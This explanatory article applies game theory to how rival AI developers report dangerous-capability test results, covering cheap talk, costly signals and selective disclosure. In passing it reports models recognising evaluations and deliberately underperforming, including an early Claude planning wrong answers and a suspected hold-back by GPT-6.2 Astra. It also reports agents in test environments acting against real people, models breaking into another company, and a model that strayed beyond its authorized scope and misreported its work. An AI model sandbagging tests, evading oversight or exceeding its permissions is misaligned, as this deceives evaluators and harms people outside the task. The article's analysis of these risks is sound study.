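# Can rival AI developers trust each other's safety test results? Game theory of disclosure when honesty cannot be checked

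## What developers report about dangerous capabilities and why the reports are doubted

Companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test the models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies publish many of the results, but few of the rivals, governments, customers and investors who read them can repeat the tests. Most readers therefore have to rely on a company with a financial interest in the results. Whether they should believe the company depends partly on what the tests can show and partly on what it would gain by misleading them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, is one way to analyze that gain.

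### Tests, thresholds and system cards

In a typical evaluation, the tester gives a model a series of questions or a scenario and analyses the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For one elaborate scenario, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from leading developers, built a simulated company network named Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model starts with network access but no login details and must gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. AISI gives it no hints about how to do this.

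A test result matters because it can reach a threshold, at which the developer's own policy or a law requires extra safeguards, delay or restricted release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets the levels High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, it counts a model as Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. After early tests of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that level. On September 3, 2026, it declared in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the measures that followed, including stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its saved copies. OpenAI also planned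 to open advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers at first. An adverse result therefore burdens the developer even when nothing has gone wrong.

Most public results appear in system cards, which developers release with their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports that argue claim by claim that the danger from its models is low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers some unreleased models and has a section on what the company redacts. Some laws require developers to file other results, and developers also exchange results privately with government testers and occasionally with rivals. Outsiders see little of what is filed or exchanged.

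Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, is a typical example. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for abilities relating to known weapons and CB-2 for abilities relating to novel ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as over CB-1 but under CB-2 because, it says, the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 under CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards that it applies to two other models. On AI research, its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and outside testing was consistent with this. On hacking, the model matched or beat two predecessors on every evaluation in the card, and Anthropic saw "no indication that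 it can develop novel offensive capabilities".

Readers can check little of this because the public version of such a model has safeguards that refuse many of the requests a tester would need to make. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgment as well as test scores, so informed parties can disagree over much the same evidence. In November, Anthropic decided that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. The blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, so it does not settle the dispute.

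### A result is a lower bound

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over the simulated network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successes show that the two models can do this under AISI's conditions, with their safeguards off and no human defenders on the network. Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability, and failure under one elicitation doesn't rule out success under a stronger one.

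A test's time limit can determine its result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A tester who stopped every run at five hours would have recorded 12 failures. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities.

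*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) states the general rule that a developer's result is a lower bound, because it measures only what the developer's own prompts, software tools and budget could get from the model. Someone with a better set-up can exceed it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation, meaning the methods used to draw out the capability, describes only one test configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation affected results on certain tasks more than the model version did. The obvious remedy is to publish the test conditions with the score and show that they match what a serious attacker would try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this point because its policy listed suitable methods but the developer offered no evidence that they were thorough enough.

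The lower bound also has a mathematical form. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and take as the result the highest level that any test detects. Tests have a sensitivity at each level of the scale. In the simplest case the sensitivity is a constant k, and if a model has passed a threshold by a distance d, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

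e^(−k·d).

With k = 1, the tests miss a model one unit past the threshold 37% of the time. Tripling the sensitivity lowers this to 5%. If the model is only a tenth of a unit past the threshold, tests with k = 1 miss it 90% of the time. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured k for real tests. On average, the result is about 1/k below the true value. Testers therefore make estimates that are too low and notice crossed thresholds too late, which are the two failures the paper describes. The paper names competition between developers as one of the causes.

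Bova and his co-authors assume that a model never passes a test beyond its ability. Real tests can also overstate a model's ability. Help Net Security notes that in Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the task easier than AISI had intended, so success did not prove that a model could complete the intended version.

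### Five ways to mislead, and honest error

Because test results are lower bounds on what a model can do, a developer that wants a low score seldom has to invent one. The crudest way to mislead is to publish a false figure, such as reporting 40 on the model card when the model scored 60. But the company's logs would still record the true score and its staff would know it, so a leak or an inspection could reveal it.

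A developer can also omit a test. It might run ten tests, dislike one result and publish the other nine accurately. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic says its hacking comparison covers the evaluations "we report in this system card". Readers can't tell whether Anthropic left any out, though the wording is not evidence that it did. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what goes into such reports.

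Weak elicitation, in which a developer publishes a true score but hasn't tried very hard to get a higher one, is harder to spot. Testing time is the easiest thing to cut. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 days or more. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed all this. Without the disclosure, a reader would have taken a four-day test for a full one. Weak elicitation also leaves the least evidence, since a developer that never finds the higher score has no record of it.

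A developer may also run no tests on an updated model and let readers assume that its predecessor's tests still apply. But there can be good reasons not to test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk tests after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people. AISI resumed most evaluation work only after tightening internet access and monitoring. It announced the pause, but if a developer stopped testing without saying so, outsiders could not tell whether it was being cautious or did not want to know the results.

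A developer can publish true and complete results too late for the decisions they should have informed. A rival that learns in March that a model crossed a threshold in December has already set its own schedule. Dated change logs let readers see such delays. The log for the GPT-6 Astra card shows that OpenAI (2026) added updated results on September 22, nearly three weeks after the release, though these concerned the model's behaviour, not its dangerous capabilities.

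These practices differ in how much lying they involve. A false figure is always a misreport, meaning a report that the developer knows is false or knows rests on a test too weak to support it. Weak elicitation is a misreport when the developer knows of the weakness and claims more than the test supports. Leaving out or delaying a true result is withholding, as long as the developer states nothing false. A developer that reports finding no sign of danger when an unpublished test found one has misreported. Skipping a test is neither misreporting nor withholding if the developer admits it.

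A developer can also report a wrong result in good faith. The cause may be an ordinary mistake, such as the router, or the model may behave differently when someone tests it. All testing assumes that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use, and Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examine how this assumption can fail in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They compare the problem to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode, though an AI model could do this without any engineer having planned it. They reproduce the reasoning of an early Claude model that found a high biology score would block its release and planned to give some wrong answers, but then gave the right ones.

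A calculation in the same paper shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a coding model has a 50% chance of being malicious, and a malicious one would write sabotaged code at random 1% of the time. If the model passes 1,000 tests cleanly, the odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious model can recognise a test, it will pass all 1,000 just as a harmless one would, so the odds remain one to one.

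Some models now voice suspicion that they are being tested, though the evidence that this affects their capability scores is thin. Anthropic found that its Claude 5.2 models did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reads the published results as showing very little progress over GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own biology tests, but large improvements on tests by an outside group, Sequitur Research. His best guess is that the model noticed OpenAI's tests and held back. Differences in the tests and in elicitation could also produce such a gap, and his account does not rule that out. If the score is too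 low, OpenAI may still have published it in good faith. An honest error differs from a misreport only in what the developer knew, which outsiders cannot observe.

### Who acts on a result

A rival developer uses a result to judge how far ahead its competitor is, which helps it decide how fast to move and how cautious it can be. If the competitor's model has crossed a threshold, the rival also has a reason to test its own models harder. Regulators compare the result with what the law, or the developer's own policy, requires at that level. Governments also pass the news on. Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. If the published result had been falsely low, organisations would have kept using those analyses.

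Customers mostly notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold when it refuses their requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. A security firm that wants fewer refusals may switch to a developer that reports less dangerous models. Investors have to guess whether a crossed threshold is good or bad news, since it is evidence of a powerful product but may also bring delay and liability.

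### Two developers and their payoffs

In game theory, a game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under every combination of choices. In this game, two developers, A and B, each release a model once per cycle and report on its dangerous capabilities. Each either reports honestly or misreports. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B reports honestly | B misreports |
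|---|---|---|
| **A reports honestly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A misreports** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones. When both developers report honestly, each gets 3, because they spend money on safeguards and accept delays, but readers can rely on their reports. A lone misreporter gets 5, because it skips the safeguards and delays, releases earlier and takes customers from its rival. The honest rival gets 0, because it still has the expense and delays, loses customers and plans using false information about its competitor. When both misreport, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead, both release dangerous models with too little protection, and readers stop believing either of them.

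If B is honest, A gets 5 by misreporting and 3 by being honest. If B misreports, A gets 1 by misreporting and 0 by being honest. A therefore does better by misreporting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both misreport and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both were honest. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own strategy, and it is the only equilibrium when the developers meet once. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Whatever one suspect does, the other does better by confessing.

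The rest of the analysis uses two differences from the table. A developer that lies while the other is honest gains g = 5 − 3 = 2. If trust collapses and both go from honesty to misreporting, each loses L = 3 − 1 = 2 per cycle. That loss comes in later cycles, so its weight depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next cycle's payoff counts relative to this one's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next cycle and 2.43 if it comes in the one after. A payoff of 3 in every cycle, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An impatient developer, or one that doubts it will still be in business, has a lower δ.

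In reality, there are more than two developers, they differ in size, and they do not report at the same time. They also sometimes do what the one-off game rules out, as when OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold and accepted restrictions on its own product. OpenAI may have been considering the future, or the true payoffs may differ from those in the table, since reporting that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is.

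The example also depends heavily on the assumption that a developer cannot infer a rival's lie from its own returns. The payoffs are expected values, averaged over good and bad luck. If an honest developer received exactly 0 every time its rival lied, it would know about the lie at once. In practice, a company's returns in any cycle also depend on prices, outages, lawsuits and the quality of the competing product. The payoffs also include the risk of a rare disaster, which does not appear in a company's accounts until it happens. The difference in averages would show over enough cycles, but the example assumes that this would take too long to be useful.

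## What a single report conveys when nobody can check it

A developer gains by misreporting only if some readers believe it, and readers who understand its motives will discount what it says. Economists study how much these readers can still learn using models of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot verify. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, add that such messages do not bind the sender. A developer's statement that its model is below a danger threshold comes close to cheap talk if outsiders cannot repeat the tests and the developer expects no penalty for lying.

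### Why vague reports can survive when exact ones cannot

In a cheap-talk game, the sender learns something the receiver does not know, such as how dangerous a model is, and then sends a message that may be false. The receiver decides what to believe and takes an action that affects both of them, such as requiring safeguards. Each player knows what the other wants. In equilibrium, the sender cannot gain by sending a different message, and the receiver correctly accounts for how the sender chooses its messages.

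*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that must put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows her ability. If it is high, her payoff is 2 in the demanding job and 0 in the undemanding one. If it is low, her payoff is 0 in the demanding job and 1 in the undemanding one. She has no reason to lie, so the company can believe her without checking. Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor performance, so that Sally's payoff there is 2 even if her ability is low. She will then claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from her claim. A developer that always wants its model to look safe is in the same position as Sally in the second case.

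Many developers probably fall between these extremes. A company may want its model to look a little safer than it is, but not so safe that banks leave themselves open to attacks and then blame the company. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium a sender in this middle case divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

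Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and readers take precautions in proportion to the danger they expect. The developer would most like them to believe a figure 10 points below the truth, and it considers a belief above that figure as bad as one below it by the same amount. Exact reports cannot be credible, because a developer whose true figure is 60 would report 50 if readers took reports at face value, and 40 if they learned to add 10.

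But the developer can credibly say "low" for any danger up to 70 and "high" for anything above. Readers who hear "low" expect a danger of 35, and readers who hear "high" expect 85. A developer at exactly 70 would like them to believe 60, which is 25 points from both, so it does not care which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers "low" and above 70 it prefers "high", so it tells the truth, because the wrong word would leave readers' estimate further from the one it wants.

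If the developer wanted to understate the result by only 5 points, it could credibly use three messages, with divisions at about 53 and 87. If it wanted to understate it by 25 points or more, no set of messages would be credible, and readers would learn nothing from its reports. Readers also learn less from a reassuring report than from an alarming one, because in the 10-point case "low" covers 70 points of the scale and "high" covers only 30. These results assume that readers know how far the developer wants to mislead them, but readers of a system card don't know this.

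Even where honest reporting is possible, there is another equilibrium in which readers ignore every report. The developer then gains nothing by matching its words to its results and may as well say the same thing every time, which makes readers right to ignore it. Economists call this babbling, and every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the players share a language and have no conflict, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Babbling is harder to dismiss between opponents. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, no equilibrium gives either player a better payoff than babbling does, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

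### When some developers always tell the truth

Farrell and Rabin also remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. To allow for this, suppose that a share h of developers always tells the truth, perhaps because their staff would refuse to lie, while the rest always say "below". Suppose also that readers cannot tell the two kinds apart and that 30% of models are above the threshold.

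Out of 100 developers, 30 then have a model above the threshold. If h = 0.5, 15 of them admit it and 15 say "below". The 70 developers whose models really are below the threshold also say "below". Readers hear "below" from 85 developers, 15 of whom are lying, so the chance that a model is above the threshold after a report of "below" is 15/85, or about 0.18. The general formula is

0.3(1 − h) / (0.3(1 − h) + 0.7).

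| Share of honest developers (h) | Reports of "below" per 100 developers | False reports among them | Chance that the model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 73 | 3 | 0.04 |

Readers learn nothing from the report if no developers are honest. If 90% are, the report removes most of the doubt, though perhaps not enough when the possible harm is a biological weapon. For readers to put the chance that the model is dangerous below 1%, more than about 97.6% of developers would have to be honest, and nobody has measured the real share.

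The chance that a model reported as "below" is actually above the threshold also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 60% of models were above the threshold, that chance would be 0.43 at h = 0.5. The same report therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve and more of them exceed the threshold. Honest developers can also be wrong. If 30% of models were above the threshold and honest developers' tests missed 37% of those, as in the earlier example of insensitive tests, the chance at h = 0.9 would be 0.16 instead of 0.04.

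An admission of "above" is much stronger evidence because, in this model, dishonest developers never say "above" and honest ones say it only when it is true. Readers can therefore be certain that the admission is true, even if only one developer in a hundred is honest. Courts give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest for much the same reason.

### When danger sells

That certainty rests on the assumption that nobody gains by saying "above", which some people in the industry doubt. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it called too dangerous for public release, and gave a small group of organizations access for security work. Cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, but some did not accept the most alarming claims (Scientific American, *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*). OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic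 of using fear to sell the model (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

By then critics were making similar charges against both companies, which had just filed preliminary papers to go public. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* quotes Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, calling their talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". Marcus was discussing policy proposals, but a high score on a hacking test could also attract investors.

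If a few developers boast, a report of "above" is no longer certain to be true. Suppose that of 100 developers, 50 are honest, 40 always say "below" and 10 always say "above" because they want to look advanced. As before, 30% of the models in each group are above the threshold. Readers then see 25 reports of "above", 15 from honest developers and 10 from boasters. All 15 honest reports are true, and 3 of the boasts happen to be true as well. The chance that a report of "above" is true is 18/25, or 72%, which is still far higher than the 30% that readers started with.

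News of danger may also put investors off. In November, the news site Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. On the same day, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Shares fall for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence.

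### Public and private reports

A public report reaches customers and investors, who may reward a dangerous capability, as well as regulators, who may impose burdens because of it. Farrell and Gibbons show that a second audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest. Their model has two possible facts and two audiences. The speaker adds up what it gains or loses by telling each audience the truth instead of the opposite. The figures below are illustrative.

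| What the developer gains by telling the truth | To customers and investors | To a regulator | To both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is above the threshold | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Model is below the threshold | −2 | +3 | +1 |

If the developer reported to each audience privately, neither could believe it. It would tell investors that a weak model was above the threshold, because telling the truth would leave it 2 worse off. It would tell the regulator that a dangerous model was below the threshold, because telling the truth would leave it 3 worse off. In public it gains 1 by telling the truth in either case, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. The developer wants to exaggerate to investors and play down the danger to the regulator, but it cannot do both in one public statement.

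A developer's report is informative only if looking advanced is worth more to a developer whose model is advanced. Here it is worth 4 to that developer, whose customers will stay once they have tried the product, and 2 to a developer whose product will disappoint them. The regulatory burden is 3, so only the first developer gains by saying "above". If looking advanced were worth 5 even to a developer with a weak model, as it might be just before a share sale, every developer would say "above" and the report would convey nothing about its model. If it were worth only 2 to everyone, every developer would say "below".

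A public audience can also prevent honesty that would be possible in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A developer might tell a government institute that its model can hack into banks, because both of them want the banks to fix the flaws first. It would not say so publicly if the announcement led to new rules that hurt it more than the fixes helped it. In that case, a private report is more credible, provided the institute keeps it confidential.

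In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience alone would also be honest with both together. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) extends the model to three possible facts and finds cases in which the speaker can credibly share information in private but not in public. OpenAI sorts models into at least three groups (below High, High and Critical), so Farrell and Gibbons's result may not hold for its reports.

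Laboratory experiments give the theory some support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that senders passed on more information in games with an honest equilibrium than in games where the only equilibrium was babbling. Adding an audience also changed communication between the sender and the first receiver.

### Two readings of the Astra declaration

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra reached both kinds of audience at once. On August 7, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was disclosing this for transparency. On September 1, two days before its launch-day safety overview, OpenAI said it now believed Astra had reached that level.

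On one reading, OpenAI admitted something against its own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a High model, but for a Critical model it requires them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Critical finding therefore restricted OpenAI's own research. It also inconvenienced customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI could have reported High again, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol, and few outsiders could have contradicted it at the time.

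On the other reading, the declaration was an advertisement. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and that it was more capable and more efficient than its predecessor. Security firms would presumably pay for such a model, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work. The warning did not delay the launch for long. By September 4, the company had released the model anyway, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

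The capability could be real under either reading, and some of the evidence for it does not depend on trusting OpenAI. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers. The maintainers could confirm that the flaws existed, but not that Astra had found them without help. AISI's later Zero Energy runs also showed that Astra was very good at hacking, though they tested only part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

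The readings differ more over what the declaration shows about OpenAI. If OpenAI gained at least as much from the admission as it lost, the admission is weak evidence that the company would admit a result that brought only burdens. An ability to help someone make a biological weapon may be such a result, since no legitimate customer wants it.

The announcement also said that OpenAI's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, but readers have less reason to believe this than its admission of danger. OpenAI reported that in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These claims may well be true, but OpenAI needed to make them to release Astra under its own framework, and its admission of the danger is not evidence that the safeguards work.

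### Why rivals mislead each other, and how paying can help

A company reporting to a rival may also want to seem stronger than it is. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied two firms that each know only their own production costs. He found that firms able to send misleading information about their costs always do so. A firm produces less when it expects its competitor to have low costs, so every firm wants to appear to have low costs.

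*Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) gives an example in which two firms sell the same product at a price of 3 minus their total output. Each unit costs a firm either 0 or 2 to make, and each firm's output is capped at a level that can be set at 0.8. A low-cost firm always produces 0.8. Two honest high-cost firms produce 1/3 each and earn 0.11 each. If one of them falsely claims to have low costs and is believed, its competitor cuts output to 0.1, and the liar produces 0.45 and earns 0.20. If the competitor has low costs, the lie makes no difference, because the competitor produces 0.8 anyway. A high-cost firm therefore never loses by lying and sometimes nearly doubles its profit. Yet before they learn their costs, both firms would be better off if they could commit to honesty.

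A firm can make its claim believable by paying to make it. Suppose half of all firms have low costs, and any firm claiming low costs must first destroy some money. On the figures above, a high-cost firm gains an average of 0.046 if its competitor believes the lie, while a low-cost firm gains 0.093 if its competitor believes the truth. If the firm must destroy 0.07, only a low-cost firm will make the claim. Economists call such a payment a costly signal. It works only if the payment is worth making for a firm that is telling the truth and not for one that is lying.

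Ziv found that signalling sometimes costs firms more than they gain from sharing information, and sometimes less. Rivals can reduce this cost by paying each other instead of destroying money. Goltsman and Pavlov found that firms can also report privately to a trusted intermediary, who cannot check the reports either and makes an announcement only if both firms report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies therefore gives up the chance to learn what its competitor will do. In the example, this keeps firms honest if at least 75% of them have low costs.

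The comparison with AI developers is loose. Ziv's firms want to look strong because a competitor that expects a strong rival retreats. An AI developer that hears it is behind might speed up instead, in which case its rival would rather look weak. A regulator can also see danger in the same score that a rival sees as strength, so whether a developer would overstate or understate its score depends on the audience.

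### What a developer can do to be believed

Statements of concern are not costly signals, because a developer that felt no concern could make them too. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically carry no information unless they reliably go together with ethical behavior. Promises also require nothing of a developer until it has to keep them. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic told Axios in November that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". In June, it had proposed a global pause in frontier development on condition that no competitor took advantage, which Daily Sabah describes as widely seen as nearly impossible to achieve soon. Anthropic risked little by making this offer, because it is unlikely to have to act on it.

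Delaying work can support a developer's admission that its model is dangerous, because a developer with an ordinary model would lose a lot by stopping work just to boast. But a delay supports the admission only if outsiders know the reason for it. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back one large training run until August 28. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the early evidence about Astra as one reason for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards and an incident in which its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, as the other. OpenAI might have paused after that incident even if Astra had been harmless.

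A forgone release is easier to see. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay reliably within its authorized scope or report its work clearly enough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety* reports that the company had planned to release it in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it may have lost only about a month of sales. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue over a model's behavior, but it is weak evidence of how the company would report a dangerous capability.

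A developer that restricts access loses the revenue from every customer it turns away, for as long as the restriction lasts. Customers can partly check this by applying for access. The sacrifice is smaller if exclusivity makes the product more desirable or if the developer soon opens access, as Anthropic did about two months after announcing Mythos. Small sacrifices add little credibility. Kartik (2005) proved in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that as the maximum a sender can give up shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes approach those of ordinary cheap talk.

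Delaying a release, forgoing it or restricting access can support a claim that a model is dangerous, but not a claim that it is below the threshold. A developer that reports "below" would normally release its model quickly and widely, whether the report was true or it was hiding a danger. To support the report, the developer needs to do something that will leave it worse off if the report is false than if it is true. It could, for example, set money aside to compensate anyone harmed by the capability it says the model lacks.

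Legal liability can have a similar effect. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus to risks, according to The Indian Express. American investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in a prospectus, so lying there carries more legal risk than lying in a blog post. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Most developers' reports fall between the two, because logs, leaks and lawsuits make some lies riskier than others.

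## Results that can be withheld but not falsified

A developer that does not dare to lie about its test results can still withhold them. If every developer is in this position, readers can trust every result they see, unlike in cheap talk, but they have to decide what to infer when a result is missing.

### How silence gives a developer away

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where a higher score means a safer model. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, and each wants its model to look as safe as possible.

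If all five say nothing, readers expect 0.5 from each, so the developer with 0.9 gains by publishing. The four that remain silent average 0.4, so the developer with 0.7 publishes too. The average of the silent group is then 0.3, so the developer with 0.5 publishes. That lowers the average to 0.2, and the developer with 0.3 publishes. Only the developer with 0.1 is left, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

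Economists call this process unraveling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyze it for sellers who know more than their customers. If it held for AI, developers would publish their results without a law requiring it, because each would want to avoid looking like the worst.

The argument depends on several conditions holding at once. Readers must know that the developer has a result, and the developer must be able to prove it at no cost. Everyone must agree on which results are better. Readers must assume the worst of a developer that stays silent, and they must reward a developer whenever their opinion of its result improves, even slightly. Agreement on which results are better is doubtful for AI, because a capability that alarms a regulator may attract investors. A silent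 developer might have a model too dangerous for the regulator or too weak for the investors, and readers would not know which to assume.

Readers of test results often cannot reward small improvements, because they have only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can stop the unraveling. Its example is a seller with a product, but the same reasoning applies to a regulator that must either allow or block a release. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the regulator allows a release if it expects a score of at least 0.75. Every developer with a score above 0.5 proves only that its score is above 0.5. Scores between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so the regulator allows the release. A developer with a score of 0.95 has no reason to prove more, because its release is already allowed. Half of all models reach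 the market, and half of those fall short of the 0.75 standard.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this game. If the regulator treated "above 0.5" as barely above 0.5, the safest developers would have to prove more, and the vague claim would no longer help the others. The outcome therefore depends on how suspicious the regulator is of true but imprecise statements. A developer's claim that its model is below a threshold is imprecise in this way, since it covers both harmless models and models just under the threshold.

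Suppose the regulator has a third option, a restricted release, which requires an expected score of 0.5 and is worth half as much to the developer as a full release. In the equilibrium that Shishkin and colleagues find is best for the developer, developers whose models score between 0.25 and about 0.31 send the same message as those whose models score above about 0.69. The group's average score is 0.75, which is enough for a full release, so some fairly dangerous models get one. A developer is unlikely to say in a system card that a model is either quite dangerous or very safe, but an index that combined many tests into one figure might hide a bad result in a similar way.

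### When readers do not know whether a result exists

A developer can also escape suspicion if readers think it may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would change the company's share price but not its later earnings. He answered that investors cannot be sure a silent manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

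The same reasoning applies to a developer that may or may not have run a test. It ran one with probability t, and scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it ran no test, it cannot prove that it didn't. If it ran one, it publishes any score above some cutoff c and otherwise says nothing.

Readers who see silence are looking at a mixture. A share 1 − t of all developers ran no test, and their models average 0.5. A share t·c ran a test and are hiding the result, and their models average c/2. The score that readers should expect from a silent developer is therefore

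((1 − t)·0.5 + t·c·(c/2)) / ((1 − t) + t·c).

A developer whose score is exactly c must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so this expression must equal c. Solving the equation gives

c = (√(1 − t) − (1 − t)) / t.

| Probability that a developer ran a test (t) | Scores hidden below (c) | Share of all developers that say nothing | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
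| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
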